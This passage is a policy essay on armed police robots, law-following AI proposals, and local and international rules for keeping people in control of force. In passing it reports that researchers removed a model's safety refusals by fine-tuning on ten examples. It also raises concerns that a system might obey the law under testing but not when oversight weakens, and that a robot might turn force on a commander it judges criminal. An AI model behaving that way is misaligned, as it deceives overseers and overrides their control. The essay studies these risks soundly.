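A supporter of robots can reply that designers decide how obedient a robot is. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. They define AI agents as systems that can do tasks on a computer as competently as human experts. They fear that people will otherwise use these agents as "AI henchmen", which would serve their masters loyally and commit crimes for them.

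*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law give AI agents duties of their own, drawn especially from core parts of constitutional and criminal law, without making them legal persons or giving them rights. It also calls for governments to verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with official power.

The proposal is mainly about software, but its reasoning also applies to armed robots. If a commander ordered a police robot to fire on a crowd sitting in a square, the robot would refuse after finding that nobody there threatened a life. Such a robot could be more reliable than the men at Józefów because fear of looking weak in front of comrades would not affect it. But it would have to judge threats, which robots cannot yet do reliably, and AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions.

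O'Keefe and colleagues say their account is a first step that leaves many questions open. People would need to solve at least three problems before relying on machines to refuse unlawful orders.

A ruler who controls parliament and the courts can make repression legal. China's constitution allowed the State Council to impose martial law in parts of Beijing, so a law-following robot might well have entered the city in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops there. It might still have refused to shoot unarmed people. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law, so a robot could have recognised that the 2024 order to keep legislators out was unlawful. The proposal to make robots follow the law works best where the law is clear and independent courts interpret it, but governments in such places are also the least likely to attack their own people.

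Designers could also program the robot to follow international human rights law, which would have prohibited East Germany's border policy even though East German law allowed it. But somebody would have to decide which treaties and rulings the robot follows, and a government that wants obedient robots will not buy one that applies foreign judgments against it.

An army that owns a robot can usually change its software. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests by training it further on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. Companies may have made newer, much more capable models harder to alter from outside, but a government that holds the model itself has far more access than those researchers had. A soldier's conscience is harder to change. When Xu refused, the army had to find a new general, but it could have updated a force of robots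 overnight.

Locks can make it harder for a dictator to change a weapon's software. A legislature could require that the army, a court and the manufacturer each approve any change, and that the weapon stop working if any of these approvals is missing. A dictator could still threaten the judge and the manufacturer, but he would need their cooperation, so a few people would again be able to refuse.

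Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side of the proposal less novel than it looks, since Spanish law already recognises entities that have duties without being full legal persons. She worries more about the technical side, because a system might appear to follow the law during testing and stop when oversight weakens. An army might discover this only during a real crackdown.

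**Is a machine that refuses orders safe?** Dahl and her colleagues distinguish between forms of disloyalty, including withdrawing cooperation and changing sides. A robot that withdrew its cooperation would lock its weapon, report the order and wait, while one that changed sides would use force against a commander it had judged to be a criminal. Engineers should rule out changing sides, because a robot that wrongly decided its own government was staging a coup could start one itself.

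Even a robot that can refuse orders only by stopping can endanger people. Militiamen who want to attack a refugee camp might fake evidence that its guards are the aggressors, and if the robots at the gate accepted it as genuine, they would all lock their weapons at once. Robots with the same software would probably all make the same decision, right or wrong, whereas individual soldiers can decide differently. Buying robots from several suppliers would reduce this risk, unless the suppliers all used the same AI model.

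A commander whose soldiers refuse an order can argue with them or send others. If a robot refuses, he will want a way to overrule it, but the refusal protects nobody if he can do that alone. He could instead be required to persuade a duty judge within minutes, as police in many countries must ask a judge for a warrant. The judge might be wrong or afraid, but the commander would again need the agreement of someone who could say no.

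## What rules would keep people in control?

A judge who can overrule a robot's refusal helps only after the police have an armed robot. Most existing rules apply earlier, when a council or police chief decides whether to arm one. American cities and states have written such rules mainly for remotely operated machines. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous machines for more than ten years.

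### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco's police had no policy on using force with robots until a state law required one. The department had acquired its robots between 2010 and 2017 and used them mainly on suspected bombs and hazardous materials. In 2011 one robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, though none exploded, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*.

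Assembly Bill 481, a California law from 2021, covers armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots and other equipment that it classes as military. Before a police force seeks money for such equipment, buys it or uses it, the force's governing body, usually the city council, must pass an ordinance. The rule also applies to equipment the force already owns, and the governing body must review its approval every year. The law makes elected officials vote in public on decisions that police used to make themselves, but it does not ban any equipment.

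While San Francisco was drafting its policy in 2022, Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence that prohibited using robots as force against anyone. The police struck it out and proposed instead that a robot could kill if lives were in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other force option. Peskin accepted this, and on 29 November the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3.

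Two days later, the San Francisco Police Department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to put guns on robots. It said that in extreme circumstances, a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building or to incapacitate or disorient a violent person inside. Only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise this.

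The department classed such a charge as "intermediate" force, or as the next category up if it seriously injured or killed someone. The category therefore depended partly on the result, which a commander cannot know when giving the order. The blasts in Maine, one of which brought down a roof, show how hard the result is to predict.

San Francisco ordinances need two votes, and opponents protested at City Hall in the week between them. On 6 December the supervisors voted to ban deadly force by robot and sent the question back to a committee. Oakland's police had already dropped their own plan within a week of proposing it, according to EFF (2022).

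AB 481 worked in San Francisco because residents found out in time and objected. The same procedure could produce the opposite result in a city that had just suffered a massacre.

### The police case for a last resort

San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that his officers needed the option in case it happened there. If a gunman were killing people from a place no officer could reach, and only a robot could stop him, more people would die under a ban.

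Such a case has to meet three conditions at once. The gunman must be about to kill, because otherwise police could wait. He must stay where he is long enough for a slow robot to reach him, and nobody else can be close enough for the blast to hurt them. The man who killed 60 people from a Las Vegas hotel window in 2017 fired for about ten minutes. Police would probably have needed longer than that to fit a charge to a robot and get it to the 32nd floor.

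The ACLU argues that situations in which a weaponised robot could resolve a crisis are easy to imagine but likely to be rare, and that the potential for overuse is large. It worries even more about drones, because they move fast and can operate far from their operators. According to the Policing Project, American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas, so there is no sign yet of the overuse the ACLU fears. But few departments have claimed the power to kill with robots.

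The case for less-lethal weapons on robots is stronger, because police could use them much more often. An officer could use a robot to send pepper spray into a room instead of going in with a gun. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill against weaponised robots, arguing that police need to be able to "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force".

In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, police used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot onto him and pinned him down. This kept officers away from him, as Newsom would want. But a robot heavy enough to hold a man down can also crush him, and a law against fitting weapons to robots might not cover driving one over somebody.

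Nobody has shown that robots of this kind reduce injuries overall. World Journal's *警用無人機遍布加州天空 隱私危機掀民怨* reports that a February 2026 study by a criminal law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found that drones shorten response times but found no evidence that they reduce police shootings or other uses of force. Most police drones carry only cameras, so the study does not directly test Newsom's claim, but supporters of less-lethal robots cannot cite camera drones as evidence for it either.

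### What the bans leave out

The first American law on armed police drones, in North Dakota, allowed them to carry "less lethal" weapons. The bill began in 2015 as a complete ban, but a lobbyist sympathetic to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

Later proposals also have gaps. Jennifer Gutiérrez, a New York City councillor, wants to ban the police from arming robots or using them in ways likely to injure people. Police policy already forbids arming robots, but the police could drop it without asking the council. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that the bill would not apply to drones. One bill in New York's state legislature targeted civilians who arm robots, while a proposal in Montana would also have applied to local police, according to Popular Science's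 *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In Atlanta, Councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari has introduced a Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act, which WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate where to draw line* (2026) describes as a response to AI in policing and the military.

In 2026, Massachusetts considered one of the most detailed bills, after an earlier version had failed. It would ban making, selling or using armed robots, and using any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Prosecutors could bring charges, and victims could sue. However, Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* explains that police could use robots in defined circumstances, including bomb disposal and emergencies with an imminent threat. San Francisco's police wanted explosive robots for such emergencies. This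 exception could free police from much of the ban unless the final wording excludes weapons.

The Policing Project would go further, with a moratorium that forbids police to arm a robot, use one in a way reasonably likely to injure or kill someone, or physically threaten anyone with one. A separate rule, which police in Lubbock would have broken, would stop robots from deliberately touching people without their consent or blocking their way, except to protect them during a rescue or keep them away from a hazard.

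It supports the moratorium on the grounds that American policing has too little effective oversight and too many legal protections for officers who do wrong, and that nobody knows enough about how such robots affect people and their rights. Neither ground implies that armed police robots are wrong in themselves, and Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told Governing that his team does not rule them out forever. During the moratorium, a task force could compare the products on sale, set standards for accuracy and data security, and consult residents of the areas where police would be most likely to use the robots.

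Oversight that is too weak for armed robots is also too weak for armed officers, but American cities already depend on armed officers and not yet on armed robots. Delaying a new weapon is easier than withdrawing one that police have trained with for years. Delay may also help police who like robots, because a badly handled killing with an armed robot could turn the public against rescue robots too.

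In June 2026 EFF set out what it thinks a ban needs. It must:

- cover both drones and ground robots;
- forbid all bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions;
- stop cities and states from buying armed machines.

San Francisco's ban falls short of this standard because it covers only deadly force, and the New York City bill falls short because it leaves out drones. The rule on purchases also matters, since a police force that has bought a weapon has a reason to find a use for it. But that rule would not have prevented the Dallas killing, because police there improvised their weapon. EFF also wants restrictions on harm by robots that police bought for other purposes.

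### Promises by companies and police departments

EFF complains that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on law. The law restricts guns and explosives more than pepper spray. Since 2018 federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it, but a weapon that seldom causes serious injury, such as pepper spray, may not count as dangerous. The law also does not apply to ground robots.

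Companies have struggled to keep their promises. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for a Taser-armed drone for use in schools. Nine of the 12 members of its ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had no power to stop the company, so its members could only make the decision embarrassing, and Axon could easily resume the project.

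In 2020 Skydio wrote that it would not put weapons on its drones and would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in an interview that he had "gotten some things wrong" and that it was not the company's place to tell the military how to use its drones. Gault (2026), in *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, says Bry was walking back the promise. Bry was answering a question about soldiers, and he did not announce an armed police drone. But Skydio supplies many police departments, and a company that lets one customer decide how to use its drones will find it harder to refuse another. Skydio also has ties to Axon, which designed the Taser drone and plans to invest in Skydio.

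Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog that New York's police call Digidog, has been more consistent. In October 2022 it and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. It then joined the Massachusetts branch of the ACLU in supporting the state's earlier bill. A legal ban would bind competitors that hadn't made the pledge, so a company that intends to keep its pledge has a commercial reason to support one.

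A police department's own policy can be just as temporary. In June 2026 the New Orleans police website carried a drone manual that allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval. A new version dated 1 July banned them. The department told Gault that the earlier text was only a draft and that it would not arm its drones. A later superintendent could restore the old wording unless an ordinance or state law prohibited it. In St. Louis, where a new policy also forbids armed drones, a board of police commissioners has to approve the rules, according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday* (2026). The board therefore makes the decision, rather than the police chief or elected councillors.

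### A treaty designed for war

Most international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty applies to armed conflict, including military occupation, but its amended first article expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. Unless states widened this scope, a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind an army at a checkpoint in occupied territory but not the same government's police at a demonstration in its capital.

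War and policing already have different rules on weapons. States have banned tear gas as a method of warfare but let police use it on crowds. They have also banned expanding bullets in war, but many police forces prefer them because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. There may be good reasons for these differences. But it would make little sense to ban autonomous weapons in war and allow them in policing, because critics such as Heyns and Brehm think these weapons are harder to justify in policing than in combat.

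The CCW also works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend what legal force it should have. It could become a binding protocol or a set of guidelines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

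Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. If the treaty applied to police, the ban on targeting people would rule out nearly any autonomous weapon they might want. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants new international law that ensures human control over force.

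In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument. The United States and Russia had voted against a similar resolution the year before. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, India has called a binding treaty premature, and the United States has generally preferred voluntary principles. Opponents also point out that a treaty might ban weapons that could prove more accurate than soldiers.

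The argument that existing law is enough is in one way stronger for policing than for war. If Brehm is right that human rights law already requires a person's active engagement in every use of force outside combat, policing needs courts that enforce that law more than it needs a new treaty. But many people have no court that can enforce it. Russia's residents, for example, lost the right to bring new abuses before the European Court of Human Rights in 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

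The General Assembly could instead start treaty negotiations outside the CCW. No single state could then block a text, and the treaty could cover police from the start. But the states with the most advanced weapons might refuse to join, as the nuclear powers did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### Rules that governments and the UN can set for themselves

The United States regulates its military's autonomous weapons through Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop, because what is appropriate may vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They check, among other things, that the weapon will work as expected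 against an enemy who adapts. Some human-supervised defensive systems that attack objects such as missiles are exempt from this review.

This kind of review can stop a badly tested weapon, but the reviewers work for the department that wants it, and the defence secretary can change the directive. The directive also covers only the Defense Department, so a city police force could buy a robot that the Pentagon had rejected.

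A 1999 bulletin from Secretary-General Kofi Annan bars UN forces from using certain weapons, including poison gas, expanding bullets and anti-personnel mines. A Secretary-General could add autonomous weapons that target people to the list, and would not need a treaty to do so. But the bulletin applies only when peacekeepers are fighting as combatants, and they spend most of their time on other work. The rule would also have to cover guarding camp gates and patrolling, and the Secretary-General could put it in the agreements under which states lend troops and equipment. States that are short of soldiers and plan to send machines instead might resist.

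Governments could also pledge not to use autonomous weapons on people at home. This could attract states that reject a general ban because they fear falling behind a rival army, since their own armies could still use the weapons abroad. It would also address the fear that a ruler with such weapons would no longer need willing police. The pledge should cover borders and any territory the state occupies. Otherwise, a government could still use the weapons where residents have the least say.

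A diplomatic pledge would be weakest against a government planning a crackdown, which is when people would most need it. The government could break the pledge overnight by updating the software of its remotely operated robots, and foreign inspectors would have trouble detecting this beforehand. A domestic law would protect people better, because a court could order the police to stop and soldiers would know that an order to switch on the weapons was illegal.

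### Does a person's approval control anything?

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. But people often trust a computer's advice even when they have evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called **automation bias**. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that usually warned them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, while students working without the computer noticed 97% of the time. When the computer gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though their gauges were correct.

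Trained crews have made mistakes similar to those of students in a simulation, although students have less reason to be careful than an officer who may kill someone. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the jets as missiles, and the crews had little time to question what their screens showed.

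Training helps, but perhaps only if it is thorough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance lessened among those who knew more. A one-day course could therefore leave officers more trusting of AI than before.

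Approvals can also become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine they had often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that he was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every target but had little control over whom the army attacked.

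Police have made the same mistake in cases that involved no weapon. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a blurred picture from a shop's camera. People had reviewed the match, and a witness had picked him out of a set of photographs, but the witness had only seen the shop's video. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or only on a photo line-up held straight after one. Police now need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

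Before an operator lets a robot fire, he should have a reason that does not come from the robot's classification, such as having heard the threat himself or a report from an officer who can see the suspect's hands. He should also have to state whose life is in danger. If he has no time to do either, his approval adds little, and the police should treat the robot as if it were acting on its own.

A police force can measure whether its operators are paying attention. Airports add pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images to check that screeners notice them. Trainers could likewise add wrong recommendations to simulated incidents and count how many the operators reject. A force whose operators approve most of these wrong recommendations should not have the robot, even if its policy describes human control carefully.

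### Matching the rule to the task

Each of the following rules could apply to a remotely operated robot as well as an autonomous one.

| Rule | Task it suits best | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each use of force | Force, when there is time to think | Shootings based on an obvious machine error | Operators' time; delay in an emergency |
| An officer stays at the scene | Contact, such as negotiation and arrest | Misunderstandings; leaving an injured person without help | Staff; some danger to the officer |
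| Limits on place and time | Observation and guarding | Routine surveillance; a robot meeting people nobody planned for | Gaps in coverage when an incident moves |
| A ban on arming or causing injury | Observation and contact | Accidental, hacked or careless use of force by robot | The rare case in which only a robot could save someone |
| Independent review | All tasks | Repeated mistakes and hidden misuse | Money; some disclosure of police methods |

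If an officer stands beside the robot, a suspect who threatens it may also threaten him, and he may shoot in self-defence. The robot was meant to prevent this. New York's operators can avoid some of this risk by staying behind cover, but close enough to get medical help to the suspect.

**Limits on place and time** work even if nobody is paying attention at the critical moment. A robot that can enter only one evacuated building, and whose permission expires after two hours, cannot be used at a protest the next day. Engineers can enforce these limits the same way they lock a weapon that has lost its radio link. The limits are less useful for armed robots in busy places, where bystanders can enter the permitted area as easily as suspects.

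The St. Louis policy shows how vague words can weaken a limit. It forbids routine surveillance and interference with lawful protest, but lets police watch a demonstration by drone if this is "tied to a legitimate public-safety purpose". Police could say that of almost any large demonstration. A limit on how low the drone may fly or how long police may keep the video would be easier to check.

**A ban on arming robots** is the only one of these rules that still works if the operator is tired, biased or under orders to do wrong. EFF adds that hackers have taken over police cameras and could do the same to armed robots. Police could still use unarmed robots. In 2016, Los Angeles County deputies used one with a claw to take a suspect's gun.

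**Independent review** comes too late to protect the first victim, and it depends on good records. In August 2026 the New Orleans City Council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The following month Bruce Reilly, the deputy director of a local advocacy group, alleged in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) that police recorded hardly any information about most flights. Reilly opposes the programme, and his article does not set out his evidence. If he is right, the council will learn very little from the reports. Software that automatically records every flight and stores a copy outside the police department would make review less dependent on the officers whose conduct is being reviewed.

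These rules can also be combined. A camera drone sent to emergency calls needs limits on where it flies and outside review of its records, but nobody has to approve each picture. When a man is barricaded in a flat, an officer nearby and an unarmed robot can do most of what police need. If a city allows a less-lethal weapon on that robot, it should require a second person to agree to its use, unless someone is about to be seriously hurt. In a refugee camp under attack, people could die during the wait for a second person's approval, so a mission would do better to keep armed peacekeepers at the gate and use its robots to give them more warning.
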